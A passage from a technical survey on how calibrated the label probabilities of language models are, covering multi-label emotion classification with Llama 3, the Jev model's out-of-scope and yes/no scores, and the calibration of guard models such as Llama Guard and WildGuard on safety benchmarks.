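The GoEmotions dataset (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) has 58,009 Reddit comments labelled with any of 27 emotions or "Neutral". It is also a test set for Jev. Zhou and Lee treated "Neutral" as the null label and removed the few comments that had both "Neutral" and an emotion. Mean average precision was 49.8% with their plain loss, 48.5% with ATLOP's and 48.3% with cross-entropy. Mean average precision measures ranking, so these results don't show whether the probabilities are correct.

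Three or five people labelled each comment. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), 83% of the comments have one label and 15% have two, but three or more people agreed on a label for only 31% of the comments. *Emo Pillars* (2025) names low agreement as one of the dataset's drawbacks, along with large differences in how common the emotions are. But the disagreement is useful for studying probabilities. If two of four annotators see joy in a comment, the target probability for joy can be 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

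### How Llama 3 writes a list of labels

Ma and colleagues merged the 27 emotions into seven: admiration, anger, fear, joy, optimism, sadness and surprise. They gave Llama 3 a comment and ten solved examples, and asked it for "none, one, or multiple" of the emotions. The model wrote its answer one label at a time. At each step, Ma and colleagues applied a softmax to the logits of the labels' first tokens.

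At each step, the larger and fine-tuned models usually put nearly all the probability on one label, then shifted it to another after writing the first. Even when the model continued, the next label was often not the runner-up from the previous step. Depending on the model, this happened in 22% to 50% of cases on GoEmotions and in 48% to 69% on a set of tweets with eleven possible emotions. On GoEmotions, at least 91% of the runners-up that were not written next did not appear later in the list either. The probabilities also gave little indication of whether the model was about to stop.

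These probabilities predict which label comes next, so even when they are correct, they can be useless as probabilities that a label applies. Suppose that joy and admiration both certainly apply, and that the model always writes "joy" first. At the first step, the correct probabilities are 1 for "joy" and 0 for "admiration". "None" is an exception, because answering "none" rules out all the other labels. Its probability at the first step is therefore an estimate of the chance that the list will be empty.

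The later labels may not yet be determined when the model writes the first one. Ma and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict Llama 3's answers from its internal state at the first label. For the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, these classifiers had an F1 score of 0.86 over all the labels it would write on GoEmotions, but only 0.44 over those after the first. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.90 and 0.22. The share of answers with several labels also roughly followed the share of solved examples in the prompt that had several labels.

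### Compare-to-None

One of Ma and colleagues' two baselines, Compare-to-None, tries to obtain every label's probability from the first step alone. It takes the label's logit, subtracts the logit of "none" and applies a sigmoid. If $p_k$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ are the two first-step probabilities, this gives

$$\sigma(s_k - s_{\text{none}}) = \frac{p_k}{p_k + p_{\text{none}}}.$$

This is the formula that gives correct probabilities under Zhou and Lee's loss, but here it fails whenever the model is confident that some emotion is present. Suppose the first step gives these probabilities for a joyful comment:

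| Label | First-step probability | Compare-to-None |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| Admiration | 0.050 | 0.980 |
| Optimism | 0.020 | 0.952 |
| Surprise | 0.015 | 0.938 |
| Sadness | 0.008 | 0.889 |
| Anger | 0.004 | 0.800 |
| Fear | 0.002 | 0.667 |
| None | 0.001 | not applicable |

Optimism gets 0.02/(0.02 + 0.001), or about 0.95, because 0.02 is twenty times as large as 0.001. The seven emotions' scores add up to 6.2, which would mean that the comment expresses almost all of them, including fear and anger.

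Compare-to-None gives the probability of a label, assuming the model will first write either that label or "none". This assumption excludes the most likely case, in which the model writes "joy". For the ten mutually exclusive relations, a model that gave "none" a probability of 0.001 and divided the rest equally would have a Compare-to-None score of 0.99 for every relation, although each relation's probability is only about 0.1.

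Small changes in $p_{\text{none}}$ have large effects on the scores. With optimism still at 0.02, its score in the example would fall from 0.95 to 0.67 if "none" had a probability of 0.01, and to 0.09 if "none" had 0.2. A threshold on these scores can therefore accept "optimism" for one comment and reject it for another, even when the model was equally likely to write it first for both. Language models also tend to give "none of the above" too little probability in exams, and the same tendency here would raise all the scores further.

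### One question per label, and the maximum over steps

Ma and colleagues compared Compare-to-None with several alternatives. In one, they asked the model about each label separately, whether it was a "reasonable" label for the text, and used the probability of "reasonable" as the score. This takes seven runs per comment. They avoided "yes" and "no" because the model sometimes output "no" for a suitable label when another fitted better.

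Another method takes each label's highest probability across all steps of the written list. If "admiration" has 0.05 at the first step and 0.85 at the second, its score is 0.85. This needs no extra runs, but the 0.85 applies only if the model has written "joy" first and goes on to write a second label. If the model had a 0.9 chance of writing "joy" first and then a 0.5 chance of continuing, the probability of "admiration" being one of the first two labels would be about 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.85, or 0.43.

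They judged each method by how closely its scores matched the share of annotators who chose each label. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences across all labels. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the annotators' choices are under the scores, and grows without limit as a wrong score becomes more confident. Lower is better for both. The table shows results for Llama 3 70B Instruct on GoEmotions and on the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (MFRC), which labels comments with six moral concerns such as care and loyalty. For comparison, it also shows BERT, a much smaller language model trained on the labelled data.

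| Method | GoEmotions NLL | GoEmotions L1 | MFRC NLL | MFRC L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare-to-None | 23.93 | 4.71 | 5.34 | 1.85 |
| Labels as written, near 1 or 0 | 24.11 | 1.31 | 19.70 | 1.07 |
| One question per label | 3.60 | 1.32 | 2.49 | 1.27 |
| Maximum over steps | 4.04 | 1.27 | 2.32 | 0.92 |
| Trained BERT | 2.72 | 0.63 | 3.00 | 0.43 |

On GoEmotions, Compare-to-None's scores were off by an average of 0.67 per label. A constant score of 0.5 for all seven emotions would be off by at most 0.5 per label, so it would have done better without using the comments at all. Compare-to-None also had an F1 score of 0.27, lower than the 0.39 for the labels the model generated.

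The gap was smaller on the moral corpus, especially for the large model. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, Compare-to-None still had an NLL of 20.23 and an L1 distance of 4.82 there, while the maximum over steps had 2.87 and 1.58. Asking one question per label also worked much worse with the small model, where its L1 distance was 3.21 on GoEmotions and 3.03 on the moral corpus.

Results were mixed on two datasets where each text has a single label. On HateXplain, whose posts are hateful, offensive or normal, the large model's L1 distance was 0.81 with Compare-to-None and 0.94 with one question per label. On MSP-Podcast, which labels emotions in speech, the distances were 1.37 and 1.45. Compare-to-None had the worse NLL on both, with 1.66 against 0.91 on HateXplain and 2.63 against 1.55 on MSP-Podcast. When the model writes only one label, the first step contains the whole answer, so label order no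 longer matters. The scores can still be overconfident, which NLL penalizes more than L1 distance does.

The better methods are less impressive than they look in the table. Ma and colleagues warn that giving every label the same low score often does well on both NLL and L1 distance, because most labels don't apply. Their test sets had 200 texts each, with equal numbers having no label, one label and several. If "several" means two and the annotators agree, a constant score of 0.1 on GoEmotions has an NLL of 2.9 and an L1 distance of 1.5. That NLL is better than the 3.60 from asking one question per label, and the L1 distance is only slightly worse than 1.32.

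Training on the labelled data usually helped more than prompting Llama 3. BERT had the lowest figures in the table except for NLL on the moral corpus, where asking one question per label and taking the maximum over steps both did better. Henning and colleagues also found that, on news topics, trained BERT classifiers were more accurate and better calibrated than Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, even when those models had similar solved examples in the prompt. Ma and colleagues tested only Llama models, so newer models from other developers may write their lists differently.

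### Agreement with annotators and calibration

A score that always equals the share of annotators who would choose the label is calibrated for the choices of a randomly selected annotator. But calibration doesn't require this agreement, because a model that always outputs the base rate is calibrated without matching the annotators' shares for individual comments.

Calibration error also depends on how a dataset combines several people's choices into one label. Suppose 60% of annotators see joy in each of 100 comments, and a model gives "joy" 0.6 for all of them. The model matches the annotators perfectly, but if the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, all 100 comments have the label "joy" and the calibration error is 0.4. Henning and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that they measure calibration against the dataset's official labels.

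A small number of annotators limits how well any model can do. In Ma and colleagues' data, GoEmotions has an average of 3.6 annotators per comment. If a label's true share is 0.5 and three people vote, the observed share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a perfect model, which would predict 0.5, is off by 0.25 on average. Compare-to-None's errors on GoEmotions are much larger, so the small number of annotators doesn't explain its failure.

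Whether a label is reasonable is also a different question from what share of annotators chose it. If one annotator in four sees surprise in a comment, "surprise" may well be a reasonable label, and a probability near 1 would be a good answer to the first question. The L1 distance would still count that probability as an error of about 0.75.

### A trained cut-off and the word "none"

A trained null label and the word "none" have different meanings whenever some label applies. For a comment that expresses only joy, Fürnkranz and colleagues' null label has to rank below "joy" and above "anger". Zhou and Lee's loss likewise pushes the null label above every absent emotion, even when other emotions are present. In Llama 3's prompt, "none" means that the comment expresses no emotion at all. "None" is therefore as wrong as "anger" for the joyful comment, and there is no reason to expect the model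 to give it a higher logit than "anger".

Asking for direct comparisons doesn't remove this problem, as another of Ma and colleagues' methods shows. Like Fürnkranz and colleagues, they compared all pairs of labels, including "none", which takes 28 questions for seven emotions. They combined the answers into one score per label and applied a sigmoid to the difference between that score and the score of "none". On GoEmotions this gave an NLL of 7.62 and an L1 distance of 2.64, better than Compare-to-None but worse than asking one question per label. When the model has to choose between "anger" and "none" for a joyful comment, both options are wrong, whereas in Fürnkranz and colleagues' training data the null label is always the right answer to that comparison.

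Fine-tuning Llama 3 to write the correct lists doesn't turn "none" into a cut-off either, because "none" never appears in a correct list with other labels. Making it a cut-off would require a loss like Zhou and Lee's and enough comments that express no emotion. Asking about one label at a time avoids the need for a shared cut-off, because "unreasonable" then refers only to the label in the question. High confidence in "joy" therefore shouldn't lead the model to label "anger" reasonable.

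## Jev: one choice with an out-of-scope option, and many yes/no questions

Users of Jev, the commercial model whose odds shift when its list of options grows, can ask it for one choice from a list that includes "out of scope", or ask a separate yes/no question about each label. With separate questions, each probability has to be calibrated on its own. In an evaluation on 37 datasets, Jev's choice probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, but its probabilities for many yes/no questions were on average five times too high.

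### What Jev returns

The company TypeSafe AI opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the published evidence. Jev's architecture and training data are not public. A request contains a text and one or more questions, and Jev returns probabilities without writing any text. A choice question lists up to 255 options, whose probabilities sum to one. A yes/no question returns the probability of "yes". A third type, not relevant here, places the text on a scale.

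All the questions in a request share the text, but Jev answers each one separately. Rajput and colleagues confirmed this by adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to a request that asked for a choice between two options. The average probability of the right option changed by less than 0.001. Jev therefore scores the options in a choice jointly and the yes/no questions separately.

*Typed Decision Models* reports that, for long lists, Jev first scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice. "Out of scope" is awkward to score in the first stage because its meaning depends on the other options.

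### CLINC150 and its three designs

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a collection of 23,700 short requests to a digital assistant. Of these, 22,500 belong to 150 intents, such as transferring money or telling a joke. The other 1,200, such as "how are my sports teams doing", belong to none of them. Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so the two are similar in style. Only about 69% of the requests that workers intended to be out of scope actually were, and experts removed the rest.

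Larson and colleagues compared three ways of recognising out-of-scope requests. The first added a 151st class to the 150 intents and trained it on out-of-scope examples, like the background class in image recognition. The second trained only on the 150 intents and rejected a request if the highest probability fell below a threshold. The third used one classifier to decide whether a request was in scope and another to name the intent of any request that passed. The table shows percentages for BERT, which had the highest in-scope accuracy.

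| Design | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope requests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Threshold | none, but 100 to set the threshold | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| In/out classifier | 250 | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| In/out classifier | 250 and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0 | 40.4 |

The highest figure for any classifier in the last column was 66%, from Rasa, a commercial-style dialogue platform, with an extra class and 250 examples.

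The extra class probably did badly in part because its base rate was wrong. Out-of-scope requests made up 100 of the 15,100 training examples but 1,000 of the 5,500 test requests. Their odds rose from 1 to 150 in training to 1 to 4.5 in the test, a factor of 33, so the usual base-rate correction would add $\ln 33 \approx 3.5$ to the out-of-scope logit. Larson and colleagues instead increased the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250. This multiplied the odds by only 2.5, but BERT then found 59% of out-of-scope requests, up from 40%. They didn't measure calibration.

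### Jev with an out-of-scope option

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, September 2026) tested Jev without training or solved examples. For each CLINC150 request, Jev chose among 151 options, one of them "out of scope". Jev named the right intent for 92.1% of the in-scope requests and found 77.6% of the out-of-scope ones. When it answered "out of scope", it was right 94.1% of the time.

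These percentages imply that Jev called about 825 requests out of scope, when 1,000 were. It assigned 224 out-of-scope requests to an intent and rejected about 49 of the 4,500 in-scope requests. Jev therefore used the out-of-scope option slightly too rarely. Language models make a much more severe form of this error with "none of the above" in exams.

The 94.1% also depends on the test set, where 18% of requests are out of scope. If only 2% were out of scope and Jev's two error rates stayed the same, Jev would be right about 59% of the time when it answered "out of scope".

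Jev's ECE was 0.025 on CLINC150 and 0.028 over all 279,925 choices from 22 datasets. On single datasets it ranged from 0.003 to 0.279, and it was generally higher where accuracy was low. These figures use only the top option and pool all the labels, so they barely measure the calibration of the "out of scope" option. That option came first for about 15% of the CLINC150 requests. An error of 0.10 in its probability on all of them would add at most 0.015 to the ECE. Deußer and colleagues published every response, so anyone can calculate the out-of-scope option's calibration without sending new requests.

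They also sent the same requests to two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Each option had a short code, and a softmax over the codes' logits gave the probabilities. On CLINC150, Qwen had an accuracy of 88.8% and an ECE of 0.037, compared with Jev's 89.5% and 0.025. Gemma had an accuracy of 68.3% and an ECE of 0.243. A general language model can come close to Jev's calibration on this task, but not every one does.

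### Many yes/no questions at once

For three datasets where a text can have several labels, Deußer and colleagues asked one yes/no question per label. They asked 28 questions about each GoEmotions comment (27 emotions and "neutral"), eight about each text in a content moderation dataset, and eight about each clause in UNFAIR-ToS, a collection of terms of service that may be unfair to consumers. About 85% of the answers were for GoEmotions comments.

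Jev's average probability of "yes" was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. At these averages, Jev's probabilities for a GoEmotions comment would add up to 5.9 labels, when only about 1.1 apply.

The ECE was 0.168, exactly the difference between the two averages, 0.209 and 0.041. Errors in opposite directions would cancel in the averages but add up in the ECE, so the two can be equal only if no bin has probabilities that are too low. A curve fitted to labelled data could therefore remove much of the distortion.

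Jev ranked the texts well, with an average AUROC of 0.873 on GoEmotions and 0.994 on UNFAIR-ToS, so Deußer and colleagues tried replacing the 0.5 threshold with one threshold per label, chosen on 1,000 separate examples to maximise F1. In the table, micro-F1 is calculated from the pooled decisions for all labels, and macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores.

| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
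|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, choices | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| ECE, many yes/no questions | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| UNFAIR-ToS micro-F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.582 | 0.302 |
| UNFAIR-ToS micro-F1, tuned | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.510 |
| GoEmotions macro-F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.211 |
| GoEmotions macro-F1, tuned | 0.353 | 0.323 | 0.267 |

Tuning improves the decisions but doesn't change the probabilities, though the tuned thresholds show how far off those probabilities are. F1 is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by the number of true labels plus the number of acceptances. Accepting one more answer that has a chance $p$ of being right adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. At the best threshold, an answer's chance of being right is therefore about half the F1. The median tuned threshold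 on GoEmotions was 0.86 and the average F1 was 0.353, so when Jev gave an emotion a probability of 0.86, the true frequency was roughly 0.18. This is only an estimate, since thresholds and F1 scores differ between emotions.

### Does isolation explain the excess?

Deußer and colleagues attribute the excess to Jev answering each question separately. Its answers therefore can't reflect that usually only one or two of the 28 emotions apply.

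However, asking about each label in isolation doesn't by itself make the probabilities too high. If each probability matched the frequency of its own label, the total would also be right, as it is for ideal sigmoids trained with cross-entropy. This doesn't require information about the other labels, but it does require the label's own base rate, which the questions in this test didn't supply.

One result from the same evaluation suggests that the base rate matters more. Deußer and colleagues asked only whether each clause in a dataset of German consumer contracts was void, so there were no other labels to isolate the question from. Only 4.9% of the clauses were void, yet the ECE was 0.264. Probabilities that are too low can contribute at most 0.049 to the ECE, because they can't fall short by more than the share of void clauses. Jev's average probability must therefore have been at least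 0.215, more than four times the true rate.

The excess disappeared when "yes" and "no" were about equally common. Across eight datasets with yes/no questions, dominated by those with many positives, the average probability was 0.465 and the observed frequency was 0.518. Jev's probabilities look roughly suited to a base rate of 50%. Adjusting a probability of 0.86 from that base rate to one of 4.1% gives 0.21, close to the 0.18 estimated from the tuned thresholds, though the agreement may be partly luck.

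Base rates alone probably don't explain the difference in calibration. On the first question of each request, the ECE was 0.176 for GoEmotions but only 0.036 for content moderation. The moderation questions came with definitions, which may have helped. Emotions are also vaguer, and annotators often disagree about them.

More information about the other labels may not remove the excess completely. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) told Jev in every yes/no question that exactly one of three labels applied. Over 160 texts, its three probabilities still added up to 1.14 on average. Support theory predicts the same kind of excess when people judge three or more possibilities one at a time. This 14% excess is much smaller than the fivefold one above, but Li and colleagues didn't repeat the questions without the statement, so we can't tell how much it helped. The excess may also be smaller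 because the average base rate with three labels is 1/3, which is much closer to one half.

Yes/no questions can be the better format. *Typed Decision Models* mentions one application where Jev's yes/no probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, were much better calibrated than its choice probabilities. Rajput and colleagues found that the ratios between yes/no probabilities hardly changed when they added more options, unlike the odds in a choice. But the option with the highest yes/no probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the same list. With 128 options, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% for Jev's choice.

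### An experiment that would separate the causes

The difference between 0.028 and 0.168 doesn't isolate the effect of the question format. Deußer and colleagues used different datasets for choices and for many-label yes/no questions, so the labels also differed in how rare and vague they were. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since the ECE for choices uses only the top option and the ECE for yes/no questions uses every label.

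The effect of the out-of-scope option is also unknown, because Deußer and colleagues never repeated a CLINC150 request without it. In a related test, Munot gave Jev and a similar model, Liquid d1, lists of tools or legal articles in which no option was correct. Both models chose an option from every list, with an average top probability between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and dataset. If, without the out-of-scope option, Jev gave the 1,000 out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 an average top probability of 0.49 and stayed calibrated on the rest, its ECE would be at least 0.09. But Munot's test doesn't show how the extra option affects Jev's answers when one of the listed intents is right.

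Sending the same 5,500 CLINC150 requests in six forms would separate the effects:

1. a choice among the 150 intents and "out of scope"
2. a choice among the 150 intents only
3. one yes/no question per intent
4. the same questions, with a statement that at most one of 150 intents applies
5. the same questions, with the intent's base rate, which is about 1 in 183
6. one yes/no question that lists all the intents and asks whether the request fits none of them

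Comparing forms 1 and 2 would show the effect of the out-of-scope option. If the identity from the first section held, each intent's probability in form 1 would be its probability in form 2 times $1 - p_0$. Comparing forms 1 and 3 would show the effect of the format, with the labels and their frequencies held fixed. If isolation causes the excess, form 4 should reduce it. If the missing base rate causes it, form 5 should reduce it more than form 4 does.

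Form 6 is a direct question about the benign class, and its answers could differ from the out-of-scope probabilities in form 1. *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (2026) compared an option to abstain with a yes/no question about whether Jev could answer. Jev leaned towards abstaining when asked the yes/no question, but not when given the option.

A fair comparison would require measuring each intent's calibration the same way in every form and sending each request several times, because Jev's answers vary. This would cost little, since Deußer and colleagues paid less than $10 for 346,009 requests. On GoEmotions, only the yes/no forms would work, because a choice can't return several emotions, and they would include a statement that most comments have one or two labels.

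### Label probabilities from open-weight models

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares ways of getting label probabilities from eleven open-weight language models. Two of its five datasets have a benign class. In CLINC150 it is called "oos", and the model is prompted to use it if no intent fits. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it is "NOT ENOUGH INFO", which applies when the evidence doesn't settle the claim. The other FEVER labels are "SUPPORTS" and "REFUTES".

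They reported accuracy and calibration only as averages over the five datasets, so the effect on "oos" and "NOT ENOUGH INFO" is unknown. Their separate results for each dataset cover only the effect of restricting the model to the listed labels. This restriction made little difference for the largest Gemma model. On CLINC150 it corrected 0.04% of answers and made none wrong, and on FEVER it corrected 0.01% and made 0.01% wrong.

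How to score a label of several tokens matters much more for calibration. If label $y$ consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, its total score is the log of the probability that the model writes all of them:

$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt. A softmax over these scores gives the label probabilities. A common variant divides $s(y)$ by $n$ so that long labels aren't at a disadvantage. Cook and Song also tried counting only the tokens at which the listed labels diverge. On CLINC150, this saved 92% of the computation steps.

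Dividing by length can inflate the score of a benign class with a long name. Suppose a model writes "SUPPORTS", a single token, with probability 0.9 and "NOT ENOUGH INFO", three tokens, with probability 0.1. Total scores give these same probabilities, but dividing by length raises "NOT ENOUGH INFO" to 0.34. Counting only diverging tokens returns it to about 0.1, because the first token already distinguishes the labels and the other two add almost nothing.

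The three rules gave Qwen 3.5 9B very different calibration. Its average ECE was 0.138 with total scores, 0.328 with division by full length, and 0.053 with division by the number of diverging tokens, while its accuracy was about 75% with each rule. Jev had an accuracy of 78.8% and an ECE of 0.086 on the same datasets. Renaming "oos" to "none of the listed intents" would raise that option's probability under division by full length, even if the model were equally likely to write either name.

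## Llama Guard and other models that answer "safe" or "unsafe"

Many guard models are language models that label a prompt or response with a single word, with "safe" as the benign class. Researchers usually test their calibration on collections where a large share of the texts is harmful, but most real messages are harmless. If a score of 0.9 is calibrated where half of the messages are harmful, the same score corresponds to a less than 1% chance of harm where only one message in 1,000 is harmful.

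### A verdict first, then a category

Meta released Llama Guard in 2023. Its input is a list of harm categories and a conversation, and it first writes "safe" or "unsafe". It names a category only after "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to get a probability from such a model. They take the logits of the two words, ignore every other word the model could have written, and apply a softmax:

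$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{s_{\text{safe}}} + e^{s_{\text{unsafe}}}} = \sigma(s_{\text{unsafe}} - s_{\text{safe}}).$$

Other guards use "yes" and "no", or "harmful" and "unharmful", in the same way.

The model writes the category after "unsafe", so the category's probability is a closed-set probability. Suppose a message has a 0.3 probability of "unsafe", and "fraud" has a probability of 0.8 once the model has written "unsafe". The probability of fraud is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, by the identity from the first section with $1 - p_0$ = 0.3. Using the 0.8 by itself repeats the mistake described there for the closed-set fraud classifier. When Llama Guard answers "safe", it gives no category probabilities, and a user who wants them has to add "unsafe" to the output and let the model continue.

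### ShieldGemma's question for each policy

Google's ShieldGemma answers a yes/no question about one policy per run, such as a policy against harassment. "No" means only that the text doesn't violate that policy, so it isn't a benign class for harm in general. If four policies each get a probability of 0.2, the chance that the text violates at least one can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 under the coherence bounds.

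Liu and colleagues left ShieldGemma out because public benchmarks follow different policies from its own. Two later studies included it. In *Safety-Flag* (July 2026), Hu found that the 9-billion-parameter version missed 50.2% of harmful texts, and noted that its policies cover only four types of harm. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues tested the 2-billion-parameter version on responses from the SafeRLHF collection. Its average precision over all thresholds was 90.9%, so it ranked the responses well, but its F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 was only 26.2%. If nearly all the responses it flagged were unsafe, it caught only about 15% of the unsafe ones. Its scores were far too low, possibly because each question covers only part of what the annotators counted as unsafe.

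### Nine guards on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement of guard calibration. They tested six guards on seven collections of prompts and nine guards on four collections of responses. A twelfth collection contained jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They calculated ECE from each guard's confidence in whichever word it output, so "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts went into the same bins. The table shows the average ECE in per cent.

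| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.8 |
| MD-Judge | not tested | 11.4 |
| HarmBench Mistral | not tested | 17.8 |
| HarmBench Llama | not tested | 28.0 |

Most of the guards were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. MD-Judge and the two Aegis models, NVIDIA's versions of Llama Guard, were exceptions. The Llama Guard models mostly erred by answering "safe". On the WildGuardMix prompts, the first Llama Guard flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones and missed 60.9% of the harmful ones.

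On jailbreak prompts, ECE ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for Llama Guard. WildGuard's F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 points of its ECE must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

Some guards also classify the prompt when they are supposed to classify the response. Liu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to classify responses that consisted of a single space. Its average probability of "safe" was 62.9% when the prompt was safe and 16.4% when the prompt was unsafe, although an empty response is harmless in both cases.

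### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$, which for two words gives

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{unsafe}} - s_{\text{safe}}}{T}\right).$$

With $T = 3$, a difference of 6 between the logits gives a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.998. The usual method is to choose the $T$ that makes the correct labels in a held-out sample most probable. A $T$ above 1 reduces overconfidence without changing any verdict.

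Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other collections. This lowered the average ECE on responses by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards, but raised it by 3.1 points for MD-Judge, presumably because that guard wasn't overconfident. No guard's average ECE on prompts fell by more than 2.2 points. Fitting $T$ on data from the same source as the test data helped more. With 100 examples from WildGuardMix, Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% when $T$ was fitted on XSTest.

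Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It gives the guard an input without content, such as a space, and treats the answer as the guard's bias. It then divides the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" for each message by their probabilities for the content-free input, and rescales the results to sum to one. Llama Guard 3 gave the space a 90.5% probability of "safe", so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 90.5/9.5, or about 9.5, for every message. A 0.2 probability of "unsafe" becomes 0.70.

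This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when there are no labelled data. However, the method assumes that a guard should give an empty message a probability of 0.5. An empty message is safe, so a guard that calls it "safe" with 90% confidence isn't biased.

The averages also include two collections that contain only harmful prompts, where any push towards "unsafe" looks like an improvement. Without those two, contextual calibration raises Llama Guard 2's average ECE from 20.7% to 22.0% and Llama Guard 3's from 19.2% to 19.9%. The problem is clearest with WildGuard, which gave the space a 99.5% probability of "safe", so the correction multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by about 200. Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, where all the prompts are harmful, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the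 OpenAI Moderation collection, where 31% are. When the guards classified responses instead of prompts, the method made seven of the nine worse.

### Guards and general-purpose models on the same texts

Safety-Flag compares four guards with six general-purpose language models. It takes about 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The table gives percentages averaged over the six benchmarks that suit the guards.

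| | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Average general-purpose model | 32.9 | 18.2 | 20.5 |

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. Without the overlapping cases, the guards' average ECE was 13%, still lower than that of the general-purpose models.

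Hu also fitted a temperature to each general-purpose model on half of the texts and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, much more than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, probably because both halves came from the same benchmarks and these models were more overconfident. The models' decisions didn't change, so Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 85% of the harmless texts even though its ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%.

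### How LLaDA-Guard scores the text instead of the label

An ordinary guard reads a text and predicts a label. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, reads a label and predicts the text. It is a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. To judge a prompt $x$, it hides some of the tokens, fills them in once with the label "unsafe" in view and once with "safe", and compares how probable the actual tokens were:

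$$s = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}).$$

By default, the model hides 15% of the tokens, scales the result up to the full length and averages over three random choices of tokens to hide. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens and the model hides six. If the log-probabilities of those six add up to 0.3 more under "unsafe" than under "safe", then $s$ = 0.3 × 40/6 = 2. If harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, that the prompt is harmful. To judge a response, the model hides only tokens in the response and leaves the prompt visible.

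This makes LLaDA-Guard less likely to judge the prompt when it should judge the response. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, for 250 pairs. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 42 for Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba. It didn't rise for ShieldGemma, which uses a different template for responses.

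Across seven collections, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of 13 guards, at 8.75%. Llama Guard 3 averaged 9.5%, WildGuard 10.9% and the largest Qwen3Guard 13.8%. But on the OpenAI Moderation prompts, LLaDA-Guard had a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3, at 16.0% compared with 7.1%.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the scoring method. When Lek and colleagues had the same network output a label directly, it ranked texts worse, but they didn't report its ECE. That comparison favours the new method, because they had trained the network for that method.

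Figures from different studies aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.9% to 14.5% for Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and XSTest, while Lek and colleagues measured 7.1% to 7.7% on the same three datasets. They must have prompted the guard differently or calculated ECE differently, so the fall from 14.4% in 2024 to 8.75% in 2026 exaggerates the progress.

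### Predicting how an unfinished response will end

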